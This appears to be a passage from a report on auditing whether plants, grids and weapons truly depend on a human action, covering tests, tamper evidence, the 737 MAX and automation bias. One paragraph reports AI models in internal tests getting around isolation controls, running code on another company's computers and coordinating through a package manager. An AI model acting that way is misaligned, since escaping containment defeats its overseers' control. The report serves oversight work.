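The team assembled four sets of commercial products, containing nine instruments and four safety controllers in total, and tested each set in both arrangements. They assumed that an intruder already controlled the management computer. They first tried to make unauthorised changes with every protection switched off, to confirm that the attempts worked. Then they switched on one protection at a time and tried again. To avoid endangering a live plant, they used test systems in the manufacturers' laboratories. The testers repeated each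 test and then demonstrated it to the test director.

The best defence was hardware write-protection on the instrument, a switch or jumper that someone has to move by hand before the instrument will accept changes. The testers never bypassed it, although it let a few maintenance commands through. All the software write-protections on the instruments relied on passcodes entered at the management computer, and the testers bypassed every one.

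Blocking by the safety controller came second. All four controllers could block the standard commands, but the testers completely bypassed the blocking on one. Three could also block commands specific to one type of instrument, but only by blocking requests for information as well, which removed some status readings from the operators' screens. With these protections switched off, the controller was no better than the multiplexer. Tinnel and Cochrane note that plants often don't use the protections, perhaps because they are hard to understand and configure.

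Protections generally worked better the closer they were to the instrument. This is good evidence for putting a human gate next to the actuator, although the tests covered changing settings, not operating valves or breakers. The sample was also small and depended on which manufacturers agreed to take part, so the share of instruments with no hardware protection, about two-thirds, may not be typical.

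An inspector can't look up how a particular instrument performed, because LOGIIC promised the manufacturers confidentiality. But she can check whether the instrument has a write-protect switch, record the switch's position, and try to change a harmless setting with the switch on.

### Taking the operators out

A negative test checks one operation at a time. To find out how much of a whole plant depends on its operators, an inspector could run a staff-withdrawal test, in which the operators stay at their desks but do not act. A supervisor watches the important measurements and ends the test if any of them reaches an agreed limit. Observers record every operation that still happens, and each operator notes every time she would normally have acted.

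Suppose the coal plant from the CIP example runs this test with its usual eight hours of fuel in the bunkers. In the first hour, signals from the grid operator raise and lower its output. In the third, a cooling pump fails and the spare starts automatically. In the fifth, a plant operator notes that she would have started the coal conveyors, but they stay off. After eight hours, the bunkers are empty and the plant shuts down.

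The changes in output and the switch to the spare pump clearly don't require a human action, at least not from anyone in the control room. As the plant was set up that day, the conveyors needed an operator to start them, but the control computer might have an automatic mode that nobody had selected. The inspector would have to follow up with a negative test on the conveyors.

The eight-hour running time depended mostly on the size of the bunkers. If staff had filled them only halfway, the plant would have stopped after four hours. A fair report would include the starting stocks with the running time, and whether maintenance crews, delivery drivers and staff at other sites also stopped work.

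A short test can also miss rare problems. Suppose a fault that needs a human repair occurs at random, on average once every ten days. There is an 82% chance (e^(−0.2)) that no such fault would occur during a two-day test, in which case the plant would seem to need less help than it does. A short test can also miss the need for cleaning, lubrication and replacing worn parts, which may not matter for months.

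Owners have good reason to refuse this test on a live plant. Nuclear operators have duties they couldn't suspend for an experiment, and shutting down any large plant is expensive. Most testing would probably have to use a training simulator. A simulator can show how the automatic controls respond to a pump failure, but it contains only the faults and supplies its builders modeled. Owners don't appear to have published such tests, so records of real emergencies may be the best substitute.

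When the Hatch reactor lost its normal water supply, the control rods went in automatically. The water fell to about 90 inches above the top of the fuel, and on the way down two backup pumping systems started by themselves and restored the level. The flow from one of them oscillated until operators took manual control, according to the NRC. Shutting down and starting the backup cooling therefore didn't need a person, but we don't know whether the pump would have settled if the operators hadn't stepped in. They could find out by leaving it alone in a withdrawal test on a simulator.

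The two kinds of test prove different things:

| Result | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Negative test: the operation doesn't happen | The commands tried don't work without the human action | Other commands, faults and plant conditions |
| Negative test: the operation happens | There is a human-free route | How many more there are |
| Withdrawal: the operation stops | The plant, as set up that day, relied on the people who withdrew | Whether another setting or program could replace them |
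| Withdrawal: the operation continues | Those people weren't necessary for it during the test | Whether someone elsewhere acted, and how long it could last |

Neither test measures how long it would take to automate the human's step. Automating the coal plant's conveyors might take a year, or an engineer might do it in an afternoon by changing one setting.

### What a functional safety assessment already covers

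Many refineries and chemical plants already have site checks that an inspector could reuse. IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems, the sensors, controllers and valves that shut down a hazardous process. It requires functional safety assessments, in which a team judges whether the system provides the protection the plant needs. The team must include at least one senior, competent person from outside the project's design team.

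The standard describes five stages for these assessments: after the hazard analysis, after the design, after installation, after some operating experience, and after any modification. The assessment after installation is the most useful here. It must take place before the hazardous process starts, and the assessors check that the installed system matches its design and has passed its final tests.

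Maintenance staff need bypasses to test a sensor without shutting the plant down. IEC 61511 requires the specification to state how staff will control each bypass and clear it afterwards. Key locks or passwords should protect the bypass switches, and operators need to know when a safety function is out of action. The plant may keep running with a bypass in place only if other measures provide enough protection. An inspector can compare the bypass log with the switch positions she has recorded. If a bypass is on but not in the log, she has reason to doubt the rest of the records.

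The standard normally requires a manual shutdown, such as an emergency stop button, that works independently of the logic solver (its term for the controller). The button should still close the valves if the controller has failed or is running the wrong program. This is a human override, like the hardwired switches in reactor control rooms.

Staff also run regular proof tests to find hidden faults in the safety system. They might feed a false high-pressure signal to the controller and check that a valve closes. According to Tinnel and Cochrane, manufacturers specify what to test and when, but leave out cybersecurity. The proof test therefore confirms that the valve closes when it should, but doesn't check what could open it again.

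During a proof test, staff could check with little extra work whether a reset requires a person. IEC 61511 normally requires a system that has shut the process down to keep it in a safe state until a reset, but it doesn't specify whether a person must do the reset. With the valve already closed for the test, an engineer could clear the false signal that triggered the shutdown, have the control computer send both a reset and an "open" command while everyone stays away from the reset button, and see whether the valve moves.

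## Can the finding be trusted if the owner hides or later changes equipment?

An inspection finding describes the equipment on the day of the visit. Suppose the inspector has traced the wires, run her negative tests and concluded that the substation breaker needs somebody to turn the key. The owner could put a jumper across the key switch the next morning, or a jumper might have been there all along, behind a panel she never opened. Later changes are an easier problem than hidden equipment, because she at least starts from equipment she has seen.

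### How long a conversion takes

Conversion time depends mostly on what is already installed. These are rough guesses for an owner with ordinary staff and suppliers:

- A software setting, such as Auto Mode, takes minutes.
- A motor that is already fitted to a valve but disconnected takes hours, or perhaps a few days. An electrician reconnects the cable, and somebody sets the motor's limits and tries the valve.
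- A new actuator takes weeks or months. The owner has to find one that fits the valve, wait for delivery, run cables to it and usually take the valve out of service.
- A robot that presses the button could take anything from an afternoon to many months. A small motor on a bracket over a pushbutton is an afternoon's work. A mobile robot that has to unlock a door, find the right panel and turn a key is much harder, but it leaves the wiring exactly as the inspector found it.

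An inspector should therefore report the disconnected motor, even though it can't move anything on the day she sees it. She should also consider that an owner can buy the actuator early and rehearse on a spare valve elsewhere, so she may find nothing at the inspected site until the last few days.

Suppose a conversion takes 10 days on site, and surprise visits come at random, on average every 90 days. The chance that at least one visit falls during the work is

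1 − e^(−10/90) ≈ 0.105,

or about 10.5%. To raise it to 95%, the inspector would have to come every 3.3 days on average. If she came on fixed dates, the owner could start the day after a visit and never be interrupted.

The auditor may still find the finished change on a later visit. If it stays in place and she would recognise it, she has a 63% chance of finding it within 90 days of completion and 98% within a year. On average, the owner will have been able to use the change for 90 days before she finds it.

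The owner may also be able to undo the change when the auditor arrives. If she spends an hour at the gatehouse, the owner has time to switch back to Manual Mode or wheel a robot into a van, but not to unbolt an actuator from a large valve. So she needs to estimate how long each change would take to reverse, as well as to make.

### Watching the equipment between visits

A tamper-evident seal is a tag or wire loop that nobody can open and close again without leaving a mark. The inspector shuts the cabinet around the key switch, seals the door, and photographs the seal's serial number and surface. On her next visit, she compares the seal with the photograph. A broken seal shows that somebody opened the door, but not what they did inside, and maintenance staff will sometimes have good reasons to open it. Even if the seal looks intact, the owner may have replaced it with a convincing copy, cut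 a hole in the back of the cabinet, or connected a wire to the circuit further along. Because of that last possibility, she would also have to seal the closing coil's terminals.

The inspector can also compare firmware hashes on each visit, but a match can't rule out a change that somebody made and reversed between visits. She could request hashes remotely every day, with a new random number each time so that the PLC can't replay an old answer. A compromised PLC might still keep an untouched copy of the original program in spare memory and compute its answers from that.

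In a signed log, the logging device signs the record of each operation with a secret key. If each entry also contains a hash of the previous one, deleting or editing an entry breaks the chain. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for how AI agents should prove their identity to online services, puts two separate flags in each signed record. One means that the agent is acting within a mandate that a person signed in advance, and the other means that a person approved this specific action. When the second flag is on, the record must also carry the person's own signature over a hash of its contents, so the agent can't turn the flag on by itself. A breaker log built this way would distinguish an operator's approval of one closing from her general permission, given at the start of the shift, to close whatever needs closing.

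Signatures also have limits. *A-Tag* (2026) proposes that a chip should sign a file only after a check that a live human is at the device, but the scheme is designed not to identify the person or test whether she has authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a signature proves that somebody's key delegated authority, but not that the person intended the specific action that followed, and that more cryptography can't fix this.

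A more basic problem is that a log records only what passes through the logger, so an operation triggered through a jumper wire leaves no entry. Many breakers have a mechanical counter, independent of the logger, that advances with every operation, and the inspector can check the log against it. If the counter has advanced by 212 since her last visit and the log has 209 entries, three operations need explaining.

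Continuous monitoring shortens the time it takes to detect a change. A sensor on the closing coil and another on the key switch could report to the inspector through a one-way link, and she would learn within seconds if current reached the coil while the key was off. The sensors wouldn't detect a manual release of the breaker's spring, and the owner might feed them false signals. If the monitoring also goes down for two hours a month, the owner can change a setting in that time but can't install an actuator, so monitoring is most useful where the conversion is slow.

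### When the AI changes and the baseline doesn't

An AI tool can change without anyone at the plant touching it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026) gives several examples: a supplier turns on a new feature in a product that the utility approved two years earlier, an employee connects an approved tool to a new data source, or a model update changes the recommendation on an operator's screen. These changes may bypass the utility's change process.

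Suppose a utility's restoration software sends fault data to a model that runs on the supplier's computers. The model returns a switching plan and a confidence score. If the score is above 0.95, the software carries out the plan, and otherwise it asks an operator. The original model never scores a plan above 0.93, so during the audit an operator approves every plan, and staff come to believe that she has to. The supplier then installs a new model that scores half its plans above 0.95, and the software carries out those plans without asking her.

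At the utility, the program, its settings and the open network ports are unchanged, and both the hash and the CIP-010 baseline still match. An inspector could ask the supplier to freeze the model version, or keep a set of 200 past faults and rerun them every week to see how many go to the operator. She would do better to notice the 0.95 threshold in the first place, because it always let the system act without a human.

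The AI system may also make the change itself. Ampyx Cyber describes OpenAI's report on internal tests in July 2026, in which models got around their isolation controls and ran code on another company's computers. Along the way, they communicated with one another through an internal package manager, an ordinary tool for installing software. A list of approved software would have included that tool.

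### What pulling back did in the 737 MAX

A redesign can also change what a control does without changing how it looks or moves. The best-documented case is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose crashes killed 346 people, though the control in that case was an override rather than a gate.

An airliner's horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, pushes the nose up or down depending on its angle. On the 737 an electric motor sets that angle, and automatic systems can command the motor. The pilot's control column moves the elevators, hinged surfaces behind the stabiliser, and also works a set of cutout switches. On the previous generation of the aircraft, a pilot who pulled the column back to raise the nose interrupted any electrical command that was moving the stabiliser to push the nose down.

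The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which made the column feel too light in some unusual manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the stabiliser to push the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. A pilot in that situation is usually pulling back, so the old pull-back cutout would have stopped MCAS when it was needed. Boeing therefore disabled that cutout while MCAS was active. Pilots could still interrupt MCAS with the trim switches on the control wheel, or disconnect the stabiliser motor's electrical commands with two switches between the seats.

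On 29 October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes more than 20 nose-down commands over six minutes from MCAS, an automatic flight control system. The crew countered them with the trim switches, but did not fully counter the last ones. MCAS could act again five seconds after each correction. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in March 2019, the crew seem to have used the cutout switches between the seats, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim and they had to keep pulling back on the control column. The cutout switches were apparently back on when MCAS made its last command.

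The FAA (2022), the US aviation regulator, confirmed that repeated commands could move the stabiliser so far that pilots couldn't counter it with the elevators alone. Boeing's revised software compares two sensors, allows one activation per event and stops while pilots can still control the aircraft with the column.

An auditor who relied on Boeing's documents would probably have missed the change to MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing hadn't updated some of its certification papers when it extended MCAS to lower speeds. Many of the papers were revisions of ones for the older model, and the description of MCAS was scattered among them. FAA staff couldn't have learned from them which signals MCAS used or how much authority it had. In Boeing's simulator tests, the stabiliser moved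 as MCAS would move it, but according to the NTSB the tests left out the false sensor reading and the alarms that came with it.

The panel recommended that the FAA refuse descriptions fragmented in this way, and an inspector of human control could adopt the same rule. She should also repeat her tests of a human control whenever the owner changes anything else that drives the same actuator, even if the control itself has not changed.

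### One hidden route is enough

An owner needs only one hidden route to bypass the human action, so the inspector has to rule out every possible route. Suppose a site has 200 panels and junction boxes, one of which hides a bypass wire, and the inspector has time to open 20. If she always opens those nearest the control room, the owner will hide the wire elsewhere. If she picks 20 at random, she has a 10% chance of opening the right one, wherever it is. Over ten visits with a new random selection each time, her chance rises to 65% if the wire stays in place. She can do much better by working back from the actuator, since only a few boxes may be close enough to matter.

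This doesn't help if the route is outside the facility she is inspecting. The breaker might work as claimed while an undeclared second line feeds the same load from another substation.

People who know about a hidden route may report it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes whistleblowers and interviews as more flexible than many technical checks, because they can cover loosely worded commitments as well as narrow claims. They are probably more useful when the owner has to involve more people. One electrician can fit a jumper, but installing a large actuator involves buyers, fitters and probably a crane driver. If each person who knows has an independent 2% chance of reporting the route in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so that year is 6% with three people and 64% with 50.

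### Inspecting a secret design

Owners can have legitimate reasons to keep an inspector out. A wiring diagram of a substation would help an attacker, and a weapon's circuits are state secrets. Managed access is a compromise in which the inspector gets what she needs to answer an agreed question and the owner hides the rest.

Arms control has a good precedent in the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, although the two looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, with little disruption to the missile bases. The paper adds that AI has no comparable instrument for detecting harmful behaviour in advance.

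A human gate may be easier to inspect this way than an AI model. At the substation, the owner could hang a sheet over everything upstream of the key switch and leave the switch, the coil and the wires between them in view. Any secret computer behind the sheet would still have to send its current through the switch. A bypass would have to join the circuit on the coil's side of the switch, so the inspector must be able to see every conductor that joins there. The arrangement doesn't work if the secret parts are on that side too.

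*AI Verification*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, applies similar thinking to military drones. It examines how to tell whether a machine contains AI and, if so, which functions the AI could command. Many experts believe this requires full access to the software. CSET also considers inspecting the hardware, assuming that an inspector who can only look at it, without time to take it apart, would learn few design secrets.

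Looking won't reveal a doctored component, however. The key switch might contain a tiny receiver that closes its contacts on command. One defence is to let the inspector choose. The owner supplies ten identical switches, and she picks one at random to install and four others to cut open. If the owner has doctored two of the ten, which gives it the best odds, the chance that a doctored switch goes in and all four she opens are clean is

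(2/10) × (70/126) ≈ 0.11.

The owner would also have a two in three chance of being caught, assuming she recognises a doctored switch when she opens one.

Alternatively, somebody other than the owner could build the gate. A neutral laboratory would publish the drawings of a simple module, with power in at one end, the actuator's wire out at the other and a key switch between them. The owner might suspect that the module contains a microphone or a remote off switch, so both the owner and the inspector should get to pick some samples and open them. The inspector would still have to confirm that nothing bypasses the module.

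### Gubrud and Altmann's glass boxes

The most developed proposal for checking human control when the owner is unwilling to cooperate concerns weapons. Gubrud and Altmann wrote *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want a ban on autonomous weapons. An armed drone that waits for a human "go" signal may already be able to find, track and rank targets by itself, so flipping one software switch could make it fully autonomous almost instantly. Gubrud and Altmann considered it virtually impossible to verify that the software has no such option, and thought armed forces would find the attempt far too intrusive anyway.

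So they proposed to check afterwards whether a person had controlled each attack. The scheme works as follows:

1. The operator and the responsible commander each hold a physical key containing an identity code. The weapon won't operate without the keys.
2. The control console records the video and data shown to the operator, a view of her hands on the controls, and the commands she gives.
3. The part of the recording that runs up to and includes the commands to select and attack the target becomes the official record. The state keeps it secret.
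4. A "glass box" on the console stores a hash of that record and the time of the attack command. The name is a play on "black box", because the box's hardware and software are public.
5. A second glass box, on the weapon, detects the shot and stores its time, along with a hash of the weapon's own data. Immediately afterwards it also receives the console's hash and time stamp over the communications link.
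6. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, check the boxes and download the hashes, which reveal nothing about the attacks.

If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks the state for the record and checks its hash against the stored one. The console's time stamp must be earlier than the shot for the command to have caused it. The hash on the weapon shows that the weapon was in contact with that console at the time.

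The scheme proves that nobody altered the record after the glass box stored its hash. It gives less assurance that the record was true to begin with. A state could have a program choose the target and issue the commands while a camera records an operator with her hands on the controls. The box would store the hash of that staged record just as securely as the hash of a real one. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that a command was a particular person's action, and claim only that forging the evidence would be hard. A state could also keep some weapons off the register. They respond that powerful autonomous weapons would need large-scale development and testing, which would be difficult to hide.

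In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann later defended the scheme as one part of a larger system that includes routine inspections and national intelligence. They think a state would then have to weigh a real risk of exposure against uncertain military benefits.

### Objections and later proposals

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) argues against that judgement. Altmann concedes that advance checks won't work, because an armed force could let inspectors read a drone's software and then upload another version once they had left. For checks after the fact, the organisation would pick attacks at random or challenge particular ones. It would wait months, perhaps up to a year, so that the records no longer helped an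 enemy. It could challenge an attack if a reaction was too fast for a person, or if a swarm would have needed an implausible number of operators.

Altmann acknowledges that nobody has systematically studied how states might cheat, and that the glass boxes still need development and testing. A weapon that destroys itself in the attack can't return with its glass box, so it would have to send the data to the control station beforehand.

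In *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons* (2026), Kendall, a former US Secretary of the Air Force, objects to the whole idea of a ban. He argues that lethal autonomy is essentially here already, and he can't see how to separate the acceptable systems from the ones a treaty would ban. Even a defensive system, for example, can shoot down an airliner. The glass boxes avoid part of this difficulty, since a rule that a person must command every attack doesn't require anyone to grade how autonomous a machine is. But Gubrud and Altmann exempt some defences against incoming missiles and shells, where people are too slow, so someone still has to define which systems qualify.

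The methods in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) depend less on the owner's cooperation. Investigators would examine reaction speeds, the size and behaviour of swarms, and the wreckage of downed drones. A drone that cannot receive remote commands almost certainly acted autonomously, while the lack of a specialised AI chip would be strong evidence that it did not. Kallenborn notes that drones flying a pre-programmed route can resemble an autonomous swarm, and that military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

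The signed records in *Agent Authenticator* could strengthen the glass boxes by tying a person's approval to one specific action, but they don't solve the problem of the staged operator.

A power station is easier to audit than a drone in almost every respect. It stays in one place, and its owner can build the requirement for a human action into the wiring, which an inspector can examine in advance. Glass boxes on the key switch and the breaker would then be secondary evidence, useful mainly for the months between inspections.

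### Do the nuclear pledges carry any verification?

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House, quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). China had earlier refused this commitment, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*, so the statement was a real diplomatic change. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the statement wasn't prompted by fear that either country was about to give AI control of its weapons. He called the principle "a good place to start", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

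The pledge doesn't provide for verification or inspections, and it doesn't define human control. It covers only the decision, so a state could keep the pledge while software produced the warning that prompted the decision and carried out every step after it.

A US policy framework from the same autumn was broader. According to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, it prohibited using AI to remove the human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use, with no waivers. But the framework applied only to US agencies and gave China nothing to inspect.

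Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight, and describes them as fragile. Gubrud and Altmann are more optimistic, because states regularly respect bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which also have no compliance measures. Those bans may be a poor comparison, though, because a blinding laser leaves injured people, while an automatic step in a launch system might leave no trace until somebody used it.

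To verify the nuclear pledge, foreign inspectors would have to follow the launch signal through codes, consoles and weapon safety devices, which are among the most secret designs either country has. Under managed access, inspectors might be shown that one console does not work without its keys, but the host would choose the console and could change its software the next day. Neither government appears to have offered even such a demonstration. An easier first step would be for each government to publish which human actions its launch system requires, since there is currently no specific claim to test.

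## Does a necessary human action involve a real human decision?

Suppose the substation breaker passes every test. It stays open until an operator turns the key, and each turn allows one closing. Each closing therefore proves that an operator acted. But if she turns the key whenever the restoration software turns on a light, the software effectively determines when the breaker closes. A staff-withdrawal test wouldn't reveal this problem, because the breaker would still stay open without her.

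For the operator to make a real decision, she needs four things:

- information that doesn't come solely from the system she is checking
- enough time to use that information
- the competence to judge it
- the authority to refuse without penalty.

An auditor can test each of these, so they are more useful for an inspection than the EU AI Act's general duty of human oversight.

### Tracing the display

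Before the operator closes the breaker, she needs to know that no repair crew is still working on the line. The software recommends closing, and her screen shows "line clear". If the same software produced that message, it gives her no information beyond the recommendation.

The auditor can trace each item on the operator's screen back to its source and note whether the software making the recommendation could have created, changed or hidden it. The operator needs at least one source that could contradict the recommendation. She might phone the crew's foreman or check whether the crew's padlocks are still on the disconnect switch.

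Items missing from an operator's screen matter as much as false ones. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) imagine a nuclear control room where an AI filters the alarms and wrongly labels a gradual drop in coolant pressure as harmless. The operator can't question an alarm she never sees, so the auditor should also compare her screen with the unfiltered list.

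### Time per approval

Most control systems can log when a request appeared and when the operator approved it. Suppose a proper check means reading six values, at about ten seconds each. If the operator approves half of her requests in less than four seconds, she isn't doing that check after those requests arrive. The number of requests also matters, because an operator who handles 400 in an eight-hour shift has an average of 72 seconds for each, even if she does nothing else.

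The auditor needs a reasonable estimate of how long a check takes. *ATIM* (2026) presents a model for predicting this in digital nuclear control rooms. Its data come from people who read multi-step procedures, found the matching values on a screen and compared them. The researchers recorded their mouse movements and response times. Timing a few of the plant's own operators would probably be good enough.

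A fast approval isn't always careless. The operator may have been following the fault for an hour before the request appeared, or she may save her effort for difficult cases. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of healthcare staff who use AI to draft documents, found that they checked about 70% of the material on average. The survey couldn't distinguish sensible selective checking from complacency. An auditor with approval logs can distinguish them somewhat better by comparing how long the operator spends on routine and unusual requests. If she spends four seconds on both, she probably isn't checking selectively.

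### When the alarm comes too late

Some processes leave too little time for even an attentive operator to respond. Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026), in *RISK*, describe a tool that checks whether enough time and control remain after an alarm for a plant's documented recovery procedure to work. It looks for ways a remote attacker could push a process towards danger while staying within its permitted limits, so that the alarm works as designed but comes too late.

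In one example, a water tank normally stands at level 80, its alarm goes off at 90 and it overflows at 100. When the water is just below the alarm level, the attacker opens the inlet fully and stops the drainage. The control system checks the level only at intervals, so the water has reached 96 by the time recovery starts. The operator correctly closes the inlet valve, but this takes about 3 seconds, during which the water keeps rising by about 1.5 units per second. The level reaches 100.5, and the tank overflows.

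To find such cases, the tool extracts rules from the PLC programs, alarm settings and recovery procedures, and uses past operating data to estimate how quickly safety margins shrink. A language model proposes manipulations, and the tool tries them on a software copy of the PLC. The researchers then confirmed the results with real PLCs. They tested the tool on a miniature factory in which two robots share a kiln, a simulated chemical plant and a simulated water treatment plant.

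| Test system | Scenarios tried | Too late to recover | Too late after improvements | Median time left at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miniature factory | 188 | 137 | 38 | 5 seconds |
| Chemical plant | 171 | 132 | 39 | 18 seconds |
| Water treatment | 158 | 123 | 34 | 7 seconds |
| Total | 517 | 392 (76%) | 111 (21%) | |

The times in the last column are for the 392 scenarios that were too late to recover. In 222 of them, the procedure couldn't restore the process in time. In the other 170, the procedure caused a further problem. For example, venting gas from an overheated reactor could overload the equipment that neutralises it. The improvements were standard ones, such as earlier alarms, limits on how fast equipment could change and extra recovery steps.

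The tool deliberately searches for cases where the alarm comes too late, so the 76% figure is not an estimate of how often this happens with real alarms. Two other attack-generating tools, which don't search for such cases, produced them in only 7% and 8% of their scenarios.

An automated agent carried out the recovery in these tests. A person would also need time to notice and understand the alarm, so she would probably do worse with 5 seconds left. She might improvise, which the agent couldn't, but Abbas and colleagues point out that the speed of the equipment would still limit her.

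They also studied the steam boiler at a commercial fertilizer plant, working offline with 12 days of operating data. In the scenario they found, an attacker gradually raised the burner's firing rate from 60% to 80% and then began closing the water supply as the boiler's water level neared the alarm threshold. The recovery procedure ran exactly as written, but the water kept falling until the protection system shut the boiler down. The plant's engineers confirmed the problem, and the plant changed its guidance so that staff intervene earlier and check that the valve responds.

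These results matter less at a gate where doing nothing is safe. But at a spillway in a storm, software that chooses when to request approval could do so too late for the operator to safely refuse, whether through bad design or on purpose. The auditor should therefore measure how long the operator could wait after each request before the delay caused harm.

### Can the operator recognise bad advice?

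Automation bias can undermine even an operator who has good information and plenty of time. The most relevant recent experiment used simulated air traffic control, which resembles control-room work. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) asked 204 students to prevent conflicts, in which aircraft pass too close to each other. The automation resolved conflicts by itself for half of the students, while for the rest it only highlighted aircraft that might conflict and the student decided what to do. In both groups, the automation missed 6 of the 30 conflicts.

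Students with the more powerful automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it had missed, but the number they resolved did not differ significantly. Whether that delay matters depends on the process. It would be harmless for a breaker that can stay open for another minute, but it is longer than the median time left when the alarm went off in two of the three systems Abbas and colleagues tested.

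Morey and colleagues found a much larger effect when the machine gave wrong advice rather than missing something. They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten past intensive-care cases each and rate their concern for each patient. For some cases, participants saw an AI's estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency care. They did 53% to 67% better with the estimate than without it when it was most accurate, but 96% to 120% worse when it was most misleading, even on cases they handled easily alone.

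The participants could see each patient's vital signs and laboratory results throughout, but neither this independent information nor the notes that the AI added to the patient's data protected them. One of the researchers suggested that the estimate, displayed as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect of the notes, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). An auditor should probably check how prominent the recommendation is on the operator's screen.

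Other evidence is more encouraging. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. On the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45%.

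Those percentages include trials where the AI was right, so they understate how often bad advice succeeded. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimate 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. Training may explain the difference, but the study can't prove this. Participants also committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which might have made them harder to sway than an operator who sees the recommendation first.

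Most of these participants were students, and experienced staff may do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did realistic versions of their own work. But experience doesn't fully prevent this bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

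An operator's certificate is therefore weak evidence of competence. A better test is to give her cases without any advice and see whether she can tell a safe closing from a dangerous one. If she can't, her approval adds little. The auditor can then show her the software's recommendations, including some that are wrong. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* similarly suggests recording a doctor's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. The most worrying cases are those where a correct first decision became an incorrect final one.

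### Reading the refusals

A low refusal rate alone doesn't show that an operator is careless. Suppose the software recommends 1,000 closings in a year, two of them dangerous. A careful operator would refuse those two, a rate of 0.2%, while a colleague who approves everything would refuse none. If all the advice were good, neither would refuse any. A high refusal rate isn't much better as evidence of care, because an operator who refused 5% of requests at random would still approve 95% of the dangerous ones.

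The auditor has to compare the operator's refusals with the quality of the software's advice. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists signs of excessive reliance, including an acceptance rate higher than the system's accuracy and a higher acceptance rate for wrong suggestions than for right ones. If the software is right 95% of the time and the operator accepts 98% of its recommendations, she must have accepted at least three wrong recommendations for every 100 the software made.

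An auditor can examine past refusals to learn whether the operator has the authority to refuse. For each refusal, the auditor can check whether a supervisor overruled her, whether another keyholder approved the same request, and whether the delay counted against her in a performance review. If there are no past refusals, the auditor can ask operators and managers what would happen after one and compare their answers.

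Small inconveniences may discourage refusals too. If approving takes one click but refusing takes a form and a phone call, a tired operator has a reason to approve. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data with an AI's help were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort.

### Planting errors

The most direct test is to give operators recommendations that the auditor knows are bad and count how many they refuse. This has to happen in a simulator, since a missed error on the real grid could energise a line that a crew is working on.

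Suppose the operators catch all 60 planted errors. If they missed 5% of such errors on average, they would catch 60 in a row only about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046), so the auditor can be 95% confident that the operators' miss rate is below about 5%. A single miss would raise this upper bound to about 7.7%.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real work. Sixty versions of the same mistake would show only that operators recognise that mistake. The frequency of bad recommendations also matters, because operators who see one every few minutes will probably be more alert than usual. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

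A realistic test needs many good recommendations for each bad one. With one error in every 100, the auditor would need 6,000 recommendations to plant 60 errors. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take 200 hours, or ten hours each for 20 operators, which might fit into their regular simulator training.

The auditor should also find out why an operator missed an error. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for studying power-grid operators that an auditor could reuse. It measures how long the operator takes to deal with a threatened fault, how many changes the operator makes to the grid, and how far equipment is outside its limits. It also uses a questionnaire about trust and a chest sensor for heart-rate variability, which tends to fall as mental workload rises. The pilot had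 only one participant, so its results are weak evidence about operators in general.

*Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* recommends interviews after simulated tasks, because an overloaded operator needs a different remedy from an inexperienced one. In a confidential interview, the auditor might also learn that the operator saw the error but was afraid to refuse.

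### Obstacle or formality?

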